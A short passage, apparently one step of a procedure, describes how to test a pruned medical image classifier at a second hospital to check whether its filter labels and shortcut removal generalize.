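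8. Repeat the accuracy tests at a second hospital, with and without the shortcut for each diagnosis. Then score the filters again and compare the overlap between hospitals with the overlap between random halves of the first hospital's images. If accuracy holds but the list changes, the pruned network may still be useful, but its filter labels don't explain why. If the labels hold but the gain disappears, another shortcut or a lost core feature may be responsible, and the engineer should examine the new errors before pruning again.
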